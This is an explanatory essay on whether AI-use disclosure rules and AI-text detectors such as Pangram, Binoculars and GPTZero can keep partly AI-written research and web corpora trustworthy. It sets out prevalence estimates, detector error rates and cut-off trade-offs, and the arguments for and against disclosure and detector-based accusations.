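# Can disclosure rules and detectors sustain trust in a corpus partly written by AI?

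## What a partly AI-written corpus is and what trust in it requires

A corpus is a body of text that people treat as one source, such as the papers of a journal, the archive of a newspaper or a crawl of the web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used large language models (programs that learn from existing text to produce new text) to write or revise a growing share of what enters such collections, and much of it is unlabeled. The two main responses under debate are disclosure rules, which require writers to state whether and how they used AI, and AI-text detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Whether these can keep a partly AI-written corpus trustworthy depends on what its users need to know.

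People who use the same paper may need to know different things about it. Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, ran articles from 13 biomedical journals through Pangram, a commercial detector. Of 5,077 papers, six appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none of the six mentioned AI, although the journals required disclosure. A doctor who reads one of them before treating a patient needs to know whether its results are true. The journal's editor needs to know whether the listed authors did the work and will take responsibility for it. An engineer collecting text to train a language model may care little about either, but needs to know whether a human or a model wrote the sentences.

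### Truth, answerability and origin

Trusting a text means believing at least three things: that its content is true, that a named person is responsible for it, and that its origin is what it appears to be. A text can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

AI origin does not settle whether a text is true. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites month by month from August 2022 to May 2025, extracted factual claims and paid people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher rate of refuted claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), although three quarters of the American adults in their survey thought that AI content was bringing them more errors. The study gives no support for treating AI origin as a proxy for falsehood, but it compared monthly averages and used only 50 annotators,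 so it could have missed a modest effect.

An author can also remain answerable for a text written with heavy use of AI. In a note in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026) lists several Claude models and OpenAI's Codex as tools for literature mapping, mathematical derivation, drafting and revision. Fourie also reports checking the cited claims and formal results, and accepts responsibility for any errors, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to contact.

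In some settings, a text's origin matters for its own sake. Hiller (2025), summarising Jabarian and Imas's working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, says the problem arises in tasks where the recipient explicitly wants human input. Jabarian and Imas give the examples of student assignments and customer reviews. A model could write an accurate review of a kettle, but the review would be worthless as testimony because nobody had used the kettle. Likewise, an AI-written essay would not show a teacher what the student can do.

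Detectors and disclosure rules can both provide evidence of whether AI wrote a text, but neither checks whether the text is true. Disclosure rules also give some indication of who is answerable for the text, because a named writer makes the disclosure.

### Degrees of AI involvement

AI can contribute to a text in many ways, which makes the text's origin harder to record. The STM Association, a trade body of academic publishers, divides AI use in manuscripts into nine classes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). The mildest uses include correcting grammar and translating a finished draft. Other classes cover suggesting references, tidying code or data, and making illustrations and graphs. Drafting has its own class. The most serious use is presenting generated content as real research data. The association's earlier guidelines,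 from 2023, recommend no disclosure for language correction and a ban on presenting generated data as real. Publishers must decide for themselves how to treat most of the uses in between.

Correcting text can be hard to distinguish from drafting it. The classification counts it as drafting when a writer uses AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", so the distinction depends largely on how one reads "significantly". A researcher who asks a chatbot to improve the English of a paragraph may get back a paragraph with two commas moved or one with a new argument in it. Jabarian and Imas note, in discussing detectors, that an institution may want to encourage grammar correction but find it difficult to separate from other uses.

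Researchers have begun to measure the degree of AI involvement in a text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use an edit ratio: the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the human original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. A ratio near 0 means that the model changed almost nothing. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that a single number can't distinguish light changes throughout a text from a few heavy ones, because both can add up to the same total. The difference matters because replacing one paragraph of the discussion may change the author's claims, while correcting two hundred articles and prepositions does not. Shan and colleagues also found that edited and generated text differ from human writing in different statistical features, so edited text is not simply a diluted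 form of generated text. Any figure for how much text is "AI-written" therefore depends on which kinds of involvement the method detects and where its user sets the threshold.

### Terms for error, origin and decay

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all texts in the pool that are AI-written. When the same detector is run on a pool with very little AI text, a larger proportion of its flags will be false accusations.

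Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and when. People who build training datasets want this record to help them identify synthetic data, which is text that one model produced and someone uses, knowingly or not, to train another. Training successive models on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

### Estimating a share and judging a document

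An engineer estimating how much of a web crawl is AI-written needs a different measurement from an editor checking a single manuscript. The engineer's task is often easier because it doesn't require deciding whether any particular text is AI-written.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show how this works with word counts. They start from 379 words whose use rose markedly in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. For any one of these words, let q be the share of texts that contain it, p the share that would contain it if nobody used a language model, m the share of model-assisted texts that contain it, and β the share of texts that had a model's help. Then

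q = (1 − β)p + βm

Holzwarth and colleagues obtain p by extending the trend of 2018–2022. They cannot observe m, but since it is at most 1, β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent, so the assisted share was at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. A single word gives a loose bound. Pooling many marker words tightens the bound because nearly every assisted text then contains at least one. In simulations, the pooled estimate came within two percentage points of the true share.

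As evidence against an individual author, the word "these" is useless. A third of all abstracts would have contained it anyway.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues use a different method to estimate the same kind of total in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025). They measure word frequencies in human-written papers and in text that a model has reworked, then find the mixture of the two that best fits the corpus. On test sets with a known AI share of 0 to 25 percent, their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

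One can also run a detector over every document, count the flags and correct the count. If the detector flags a share f of the corpus, the true share is

(f − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, apply this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues. That method gave an AI share of 13.1 percent for computer science review papers from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. With a false positive rate that high and no misses, a raw share of 30 percent would fall to about 19 percent after correction. The adjustment corrects the total, but an editor cannot use it to determine whether a particular flagged manuscript was written by a human. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written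 with language-model assistance*, accordingly describe their figure as "a property of the population rather than a verdict on any one paper".

Estimates of total AI use are also uncertain because nobody can observe how people would write today if language models did not exist. Scientists may pick up words that models use often by reading them elsewhere, or avoid those words because they have become notorious. Saad and Ting extended the pre-2020 baseline to the present under three different assumptions. Their headline estimate for 2025 is 54 percent of astronomy papers, and a different choice of assumption can raise it by as much as 26 percentage points. When they also varied the calibration and other parts of the model, the estimate never fell below 36 percent.

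### How much text appears to be AI-written

Recent estimates use both word counts and detectors. For the web, the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied an open model from Pangram to pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive often used to train AI. Dolezal and colleagues applied Pangram's commercial model to new sites in the Internet Archive. The company Graphite sampled 55,400 web addresses from Common Crawl, restricting the sample to articles and listicles; its results appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). For economics, *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) applied Pangram to National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers and to economics papers on the preprint server arXiv.

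| Source | Texts | Date of texts (or of the analysis) | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages of any age | July 2026 crawl | Detector score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 crawl | Same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | First half of 2025 | Detector: generated or assisted | Up to 35% |
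| Axios (Graphite) | New web articles and listicles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | Primarily AI-generated | About half |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham | Economics papers on arXiv | Analysis published in September 2026 | At least one flagged 300-word window | Almost 50% |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham | NBER working papers | Analysis published in September 2026 | Same | Roughly 25% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science abstracts on arXiv, without reviews | 2025 | Word frequencies; detector | 19%; 23% |
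| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, full text | 2025 | Excess of marker words | 54% |
| Richard She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals | 2025 | At least one flagged passage | 12.4% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, full text | December 2025 | Excess of marker words | 89% |

The three web studies disagree less than they seem to. A crawl picks up pages from every year of the web's existence, including those written before ChatGPT, which keeps the overall figure at 10 percent. The 35 percent figure needs caution because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. Graphite's figure is higher, but it covers only articles and listicles. AI text is also unevenly spread. In samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on about 9 percent of .com pages,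 5 percent of .org pages and 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages, so the amount of AI text in a dataset depends heavily on which sites its builder keeps.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham's economics figures, Pangram flagged almost none of the papers from 2022, so it is hard to attribute the later rise, which was steepest in 2025, to false alarms. But the rise is in the share of papers with at least one flagged 300-word window. An economics paper contains dozens of these windows, and a paper with one flagged window counts the same as a paper that a model wrote throughout.

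The gap between 12.4 and 89 percent in biomedicine is the widest in the table, even though the two figures describe overlapping literature. Part of the gap comes from the samples. She's 13 journals include highly selective ones such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where flagged text was rare, and the 12.4 percent covers all of 2025, while the 89 percent covers only December. (Holzwarth and colleagues put the full-year share at 77 percent.) Most of the rest probably comes from what each method detects. A few marker words left by language polishing add to the 89 percent, whereas Pangram, as She used it, flags a passage only when the whole passage looks machine-made. If so, most biomedical papers now involve a model somewhere, but far fewer contain passages that a model composed.

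Agreement among the detector-based studies deserves some caution because nearly all of them rely on Pangram products, so a blind spot in those detectors would affect both the web figures and the economics figures. Pangram also gave free usage to Goldsmith-Pinkham and to Dolezal and colleagues, and both disclose this. Dolezal and colleagues applied for the grant only after comparing four detectors and choosing Pangram's. If the studies do share an error in one direction, they probably undercount AI text, since Epoch AI, a research group, found that a substantial share of AI text imitating a particular author's style goes undetected.

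## Four views on how to keep such a corpus trustworthy

Editors, publishers and platforms are choosing among four ways to keep a partly AI-written corpus trustworthy. They can use detectors to catch AI text that writers pass off as their own, build a norm of disclosure, judge the work and hold its author responsible regardless of what wrote the sentences, or record a text's origin during writing. Institutions can combine these, as the newsletter platform Substack has done with detection and disclosure. But people who favor different approaches usually disagree about what goes wrong when AI text enters a corpus unannounced.

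### Catching AI text that writers pass off as their own

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, calls presenting AI writing as one's own work "a form of fraud". Whitcomb doesn't object to people enjoying AI prose, and grants that a masterpiece would still be a masterpiece if a robot had produced it. On this argument, a detector's inability to judge the quality or truth of a text doesn't matter, because the fraud concerns who wrote it, which is what the detector estimates.

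Chris Best of Substack makes a similar case on behalf of readers. *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* quotes Best blaming "a mismatch between a reader's expectation and reality", especially when readers unknowingly give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. Best calls this "Claudefishing", after Anthropic's model Claude and "catfishing", the use of a false identity online. Substack now lets readers run Pangram on posts. Writers can scan their drafts before publishing, turn off scanning for any post, or attach a "How I make this" statement.

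Supporters of detection doubt that rules alone will keep writers honest. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), a round-up of press commentary, publishers have put strict AI clauses into book contracts, but many writers think these clauses can't be enforced because they rely on the honor system. Someone willing to submit an AI-written novel as their own would presumably sign the clause too. Publishers therefore also use the AI detector Pangram to vet manuscripts.

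In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, Chakrabarty (2026) argues that the sheer amount of generated text is harming scholarship and literature, beyond the harm done by any single deception. Chakrabarty also answers critics who call the detectors racist because the writers accused in several recent scandals were not white. Chakrabarty knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors, and argues that holding writers of color to lower standards is itself racist. Chakrabarty concedes that the detector Pangram is imperfect, but would be very hard to convince that a human alone had written a text it flags as 100 percent AI.

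### Making disclosure part of the method

Supporters of disclosure want readers to know how a text was produced, and think the writer is the best person to tell them. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, spent a week in September 2026 reading 152 new mathematics preprints and emailing each paper's authors to ask for a statement on AI use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) compares such a statement to a methodology section. De Bie says it should name the models, the sections, theorems or lemmas they contributed to, and whether they were used for exploring, proving or reviewing. Authors who used no AI should say so too. De Bie warns against the word "proofreading" because it could mean checking a proof or checking its grammar.

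A detailed disclosure helps referees in a way that "we used ChatGPT" cannot, because a referee who knows that a model proved a particular lemma can check that lemma more carefully. Ntampaka (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, would have researchers report how AI took part in the work instead of whether it did, including which outputs they accepted or rejected, because other people can repeat an analysis only if they know what went into it. At the publisher JMIR, Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, likewise asks authors to report AI tools in the methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument.

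William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came to see disclosure as urgent while helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Kretschmer (2026) writes in *On AI Disclosures* that submissions ran about 50 percent above expectations. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI, and only half of those were obvious at once. One of the others got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs were empty. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but it was vague. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences should require detailed statements, but accepts that these will not solve every problem.

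*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues for requiring disclosure rather than inviting it, drawing on George Akerlof's 1970 work on adverse selection. In Akerlof's example of used cars, buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw and the market gets worse. In academic publishing, an evaluator who cannot tell careful AI-assisted work from careless work may mark down all work that discloses AI use. Careful authors then have a reason not to disclose, and voluntary disclosure never becomes a workable standard. The paper also notes that many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI, so reviewers who have used it cannot disclose this without admitting a violation.

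Publishers are moving toward firmer rules. Springer has told the editorial board De Bie serves on that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) announced new guidelines after a survey found that 74 percent of researchers were unclear about when to disclose. A common standard might reduce that confusion. The International Science Council's consultation paper, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026), compares AI to a car, which is safe and useful only because of traffic laws, driver training and road design. A preliminary statement from the consultation, which the African university association SARUA has published, would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement". Authors would not have to report every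 punctuation fix, but they would still have to decide what counts as substantive.

### Judging the work and holding its author answerable

The University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* (2026) criticizes the stock sentence about language editing and grammar checking that now appears in biomedical journals. Such a disclosure can be honest and still not help readers decide whether to believe the paper, because it describes a process rather than the risk to the findings.

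Marcin Mirończuk, of Poland's National Information Processing Institute, proposes a different test of responsible use in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026). The test is authorial warrant, a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their contribution. Contributors need not be able to produce the result from scratch, and in a large collaboration each answers only for their own part. At SODA, one team told Kretschmer and the other reviewers that a model had generated its entire submission and that no one on the team had read it. The team had by then disclosed its AI use, but it still could not have defended the paper.

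Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting and language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes the basis for a substantive choice. Asking a model for a list of possible references is routine if the researcher then assesses each source and searches for others independently, but cognitive if the researcher relies on the model to determine which sources matter. Cognitive delegation is also permissible, provided the researcher evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, for instance by checking sources, running tests or comparing alternatives.

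This view gives disclosure a smaller role, at least where AI has affected only the prose. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) state their position in their title, *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. In a later proposal, summarized by Mirończuk, Resnik and Hosseini would make disclosure mandatory when AI use is intentional and substantial, optional for uses such as editing or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as suggesting a phrase.

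Outside research, some writers object that scoring a piece's sentences doesn't capture what makes it theirs. Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old who uses AI tools, wrote in a post quoted by Substack that a detector cannot identify who had the original thought, lived the experience or rejected the first version. Sam Illingworth, a professor quoted by 404 Media, likened Substack's scans to a witch hunt. Substack says its users are concerned, among other things, that people may scrutinize one another's process instead of engaging with the work.

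### Recording origin at the source

Anyone who examines only a finished text has to guess how it was written. A record made by the model's developer or the writer while the text was being written would provide evidence.

Developers could mark their models' output with a watermark. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, thinks governments missed an opportunity to require this. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Bender (2026) argues that we would "live in a different world" had we insisted on watermarking at the source, with large penalties for anyone who set up a system without it. Without penalties, a developer can leave the watermark out. Fortune (2025) similarly notes that a detection approach that relies on AI vendors' cooperation is not always available.

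Writers can also keep records. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) observes that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, but journals ask only whether researchers used AI, not which choices it shaped. Trattner recommends keeping a short record during the work. Suppose a biologist asks a model to rank twenty genes and then studies the top three. Readers would learn nothing about the other seventeen from the statement "AI assisted the analysis", but with a dated note of the ranking, they could question it.

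Hu, whose 2026 argument Mirończuk reports, has another reason for preferring documented workflows to probability scores. The prospect of detection imposes a "style tax": researchers simplify their grammar and flatten their prose to avoid looking machine-generated. Something similar has happened in journalism, where Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, one of the commentators in The Week, runs drafts through Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences to pass its check. A record of how the piece was written would make that rewriting unnecessary.

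### The case against relying on detector scores

Bender wrote her essay after a critic in *The Atlantic* accused Simbarashe Kundizeza, winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, of using a language model. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), Kundizeza was cleared of the allegation. Bender considers the demands for proof placed on Black authors the larger story, but her essay mainly explains why people should not be reassured by claims that a detector is "accurate".

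Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct:

accuracy = (AI texts flagged + human texts passed) / all texts tested

This accuracy figure counts missing an AI text and falsely accusing a person of using AI as equal errors, though their consequences are very different. It also depends on the mix of texts in the test. If five of 100 essays are AI-written, a program that labels every essay as human will score 95 percent without catching any of the five.

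Looking at either error alone is misleading too, because a detector can always reduce one by increasing the other. Bender explains that a program that flags everything has no false negatives, and one that flags nothing has no false positives. Yet Pangram's website carries case studies that each report only one kind of error. In one, the detector missed two of 1,000 texts from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another, it flagged none of 25,996 student essays written by humans. Bender finds the second result especially suspect, since in her field perfect results "usually point to something wrong with the evaluation setup". For example, the detector may have been trained on the same essays it was tested on.

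Even a correctly measured false positive rate is easy to misread. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organizer of a romance-book community takes a rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged passage has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. The rate is actually the share of human-written passages that get flagged. If a platform scanned a million human-written passages and 1,000 AI passages, it would get about 100 false flags and at most 1,000 correct ones, so at least about one flag in eleven would be false.

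In *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, Wessel Reijers (2026) sets aside the question of accuracy by imagining a parent who writes a reliable program for catching exam cheats. In one version, the parent gives it to the teacher at their own child's school, who talks openly with the students, and the cheating subsides. In the other, the parent scans exams all over the world, contacts schools they know nothing about, and is outraged when one replies that it investigated and found no cheating. The program is equally accurate in both versions, but most people would find only the first use appropriate.

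Reijers argues that a detector score in a public dispute works as an accusation. In a court or an internal inquiry, procedures govern who may bring evidence and when, and the accuser normally needs a real stake in the outcome. An outsider cannot insist on being heard in a company's fraud inquiry, even if the accusation is true. Reijers anticipates the objection that Pangram is only an instrument and that users are to blame for misusing it. Reijers replies that a tool anyone can use on any text encourages people to ignore context, and that users who believe they have the truth on their side feel entitled to accuse.

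### The defenders' reply

Some of Pangram's supporters accept Bender's point about accuracy. Wheeler recommends Pangram in *Pangram is good*, but says that overall accuracy is of little use because nobody can know the share of AI writing in a real corpus, and that false positives are the biggest concern. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, cites both a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a false negative rate of 0.34 percent from the company's own paper. Having both figures answers the complaint about one-sided reporting, but not the worry that the tests behind them were too easy.

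The perfect score is less suspicious than it looks. At a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent, 25,996 essays would produce about one false flag on average, and none roughly a third of the time. But this calculation relies on the company's own rate, which contaminated test data could also have made too low. Whitcomb tried to rule out contamination by scanning two unpublished science fiction novels written years before ChatGPT, along with some newer blog posts. Pangram flagged none of the 80,000 words. Since Pangram could not have trained on the novels, memorization cannot explain their result. But both novels are by the same writer, and Whitcomb acknowledges that the detector might misjudge only certain styles.

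At least one critic has changed position. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, had argued that detection was useful only for studying whole populations of texts. After going back to the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists, Requarth now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, even in short passages. Requarth is still unsure whether the companies' error rates hold up in everyday use.

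None of this answers Reijers, who never disputed the detectors' accuracy. A better reply is that many people who use detectors have a stake in the writing they check. A journal editor has to decide whether to publish a manuscript, and a subscriber has paid for a newsletter. Reijers's argument allows both to use detectors, particularly if the writer can respond before anyone acts on the score. It is a strong objection to strangers scanning a prize-winning story and announcing the result online.

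### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can help to settle.

- How low are detector errors, and how evenly do they fall? Enforcement is fair only if false accusations are rare for every group of writers. Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, worries that they might cluster in groups that the validation studies never identified, and knows of no plan by Pangram or Substack to estimate total error rates in actual use.
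- Does detection survive editing? Ronacher notes that people who use a model as a writing assistant may find Pangram calling their posts 100 percent AI when they don't feel that they are. Meanwhile, someone set on deception may edit a generated text until it passes.
- Will writers disclose? Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues, yet hesitate to mention it in a paper for fear of being judged. If most writers stay silent, a missing statement tells a reader very little.
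- Does disclosure help trust? A true label can still mislead. *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* recalls a photograph that Meta labeled "Made with AI" because AI had played some part in the editing. Most viewers took the label to mean that AI had generated the image.
- Does checking the work scale? Holding authors answerable requires somebody to read closely and ask questions. Some of SODA's expert reviewers missed a paper's empty proofs in a year when submissions far exceeded expectations, and models can produce papers much faster than referees can read them.
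- Does training need labels of origin? An engineer filtering a web crawl cannot question the author of every page. If synthetic data damages the models that learn from it, the engineer needs detectors or records of provenance even when every sentence is true. If filtering for quality is enough, the case for labeling all AI text becomes much weaker.

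## How AI-text detectors work and how often they err

An AI-text detector gives a passage a score and compares it with a cut-off to decide whether to label the passage as AI-written. Developers produce the score in three main ways: they measure how predictable the words are to a language model, compare the probabilities that two models assign, or train a classifier on texts of known origin. These methods make different kinds of mistakes, which an overall error rate can hide.

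### Word predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the tokens before it. To test a finished text, one can run it through a model and look up the probability of each token that the writer actually used. A token with a low probability is surprising to the model. Perplexity averages this surprise over a text of L tokens:

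log perplexity = −(1/L) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token L)]

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 2.8, the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If the writer replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 0.001, perplexity rises to about 11.

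Models tend to choose tokens they rate as likely, so their output usually has low perplexity. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used the older model GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 that GPT-4 Turbo wrote on similar topics. The AI essays were less surprising on average, and the surprise varied less within each essay. This variation is often called burstiness. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both perplexity and burstiness.

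Perplexity alone is a poor guide because it depends heavily on the topic. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together, so a model without access to the prompt assigns the answer a low probability, and a simple perplexity detector would classify it as human. Famous documents can cause the opposite error. The US Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that language models can predict its wording, so a perplexity detector may flag it as AI. Plain human prose can also be predictable, so these detectors may be unfair to non-native writers.

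### Comparisons between two models

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for topic by using two closely related language models. It first measures the log perplexity of the text under one model. It then measures how surprising one model's predictions for each position are to the other, which gives the cross-perplexity. The score is the ratio of the two:

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

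Cross-perplexity estimates how surprising a machine's continuation would be at the same point in the text. An odd topic raises both numbers, so their ratio changes less than perplexity does. Human text scores around 1 on average, and the detector flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well within the AI range, despite its high perplexity.

In tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars caught more than 90 percent of the text from ChatGPT and other models at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. But the ratio still misclassifies some famous documents. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 well-known texts they tried fell on the AI side of the cut-off. Binoculars estimates how easily a language model could have produced a text, which is usually, but not always, a good clue to whether one did.

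Binoculars also depends on how well its two models predict text in a given language. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that it caught only about 15 percent of the AI text in a non-English benchmark, and they used it only for English pages.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare the writer's words with words that a model might have chosen instead. At each position in the text, their program draws thousands of alternative tokens from a model's predictions. It then calculates

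score = (log probability of the actual text − average for the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

AI text typically scored around 3, meaning its tokens were about three standard deviations more probable than random draws, while human text scored close to 0. Testers rarely know which model may have written a text, so they can use one open model to draw the random tokens and another to score them. Bao and colleagues could flag 80 percent of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human text. That false positive rate is much higher than the one reported for Binoculars, though the two teams used different texts.

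Anyone with suitable hardware can run these methods on open models, without collecting examples of AI writing first.

### Classifiers trained on labeled text

Pangram is a neural network trained on many examples of human and AI writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company built an early version, starting with a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length. For a restaurant review, the prompt would include the business's name, the star rating and the word count. Without this matching, the network might have learned to tell human and AI texts apart by length or subject, which would be useless for judging a new document.

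Adding more randomly chosen examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of text, because most were already easy to classify. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network over the rest of the human documents to find those it wrongly flagged as AI. They generated an AI counterpart for each, added both to the training set and retrained the network. They repeated this until performance stopped improving. On roughly 4 million human documents kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29 to 0.02 percent. For Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34 to 0.05 percent.

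The process works best for kinds of writing that developers can collect in bulk. Emi and Spero tested this by leaving email out of the training data. Their classifier then flagged 0.8 percent of the emails in a public archive from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, which was 40 times the average rate on the other documents. After they trained it on most of the archive, it made no errors on 1,000 emails they had set aside. A very low average error rate may therefore not hold for an unfamiliar kind of text, such as a patent or a village newsletter.

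Since 2026, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt has been able to detect AI text about as well as a trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access, and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the classifier Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans, while Pangram flagged none. In 2024, GPT-4o had judged prose correctly only 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, but the results hardly favor the company, since using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for the same task costs less than a tenth as much as using Pangram.

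General-purpose models can also quote passages to support a verdict, which gives an accused writer something specific to answer. But the reason a model gives may have had little influence on its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed.

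### Trading one error for the other

Somebody has to choose the cut-off score for labelling text as AI, whichever method produces the score. A higher cut-off means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. For one recent version of its detector, Pangram interprets scores of up to 0.25 as human, scores of 0.75 or more as AI, and scores in between as one of two grades of AI assistance. Pangram also adjusts the underlying scores to make false positives rarer, according to the company's notes on version 3.1.

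Jabarian and Imas measured this trade-off in an August 2025 paper, revised that September. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write passages to match. They tested all the passages with Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the open-source classifier RoBERTa. The table gives the results for two of the detectors, using text from Claude Opus 4 to measure misses.

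| Cut-off | Pangram: human text flagged | Pangram: AI text missed | Originality.ai: human text flagged | Originality.ai: AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.2% | 0.27% | 29.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 35.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2.2% | 0.11% | 37.3% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 2.5% | 0.11% | 39.6% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 2.9% | 0.11% | 42.4% |

Moving Pangram's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 removed its two false positives, but it then missed about one more AI passage in every hundred. The open-source classifier, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, flagged about 90 percent of human passages even at the strictest cut-off.

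Scores from different detectors aren't comparable, so a journal can't set one cutoff, such as 0.5, for all of them. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate. It would then adjust each detector's cutoff to stay below that cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. A university that expels students might set a very low cap, whereas a website screening for spam could accept a higher one. Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram could meet a 0.5 percent cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

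The idea is sound, but their sample of 1,992 passages is too small for the strictest cap they tried, a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. That cap works out to 0.2 false positives, so in practice it allowed none. They also set the cut-offs on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes any detector look somewhat better than it would on new text.

The ranking of the detectors is also in dispute. GPTZero says that Jabarian and Imas used the wrong output from its system, an average of sentence scores instead of the score for the whole document. In the company's own rerun, GPTZero and Pangram each flagged one human passage, while GPTZero missed 0.7 percent of the AI texts and Pangram missed 1.1 percent. But the rerun used a version of GPTZero from December 2025, several months after the original test, so it doesn't show how the earlier version would have done with the document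 score.

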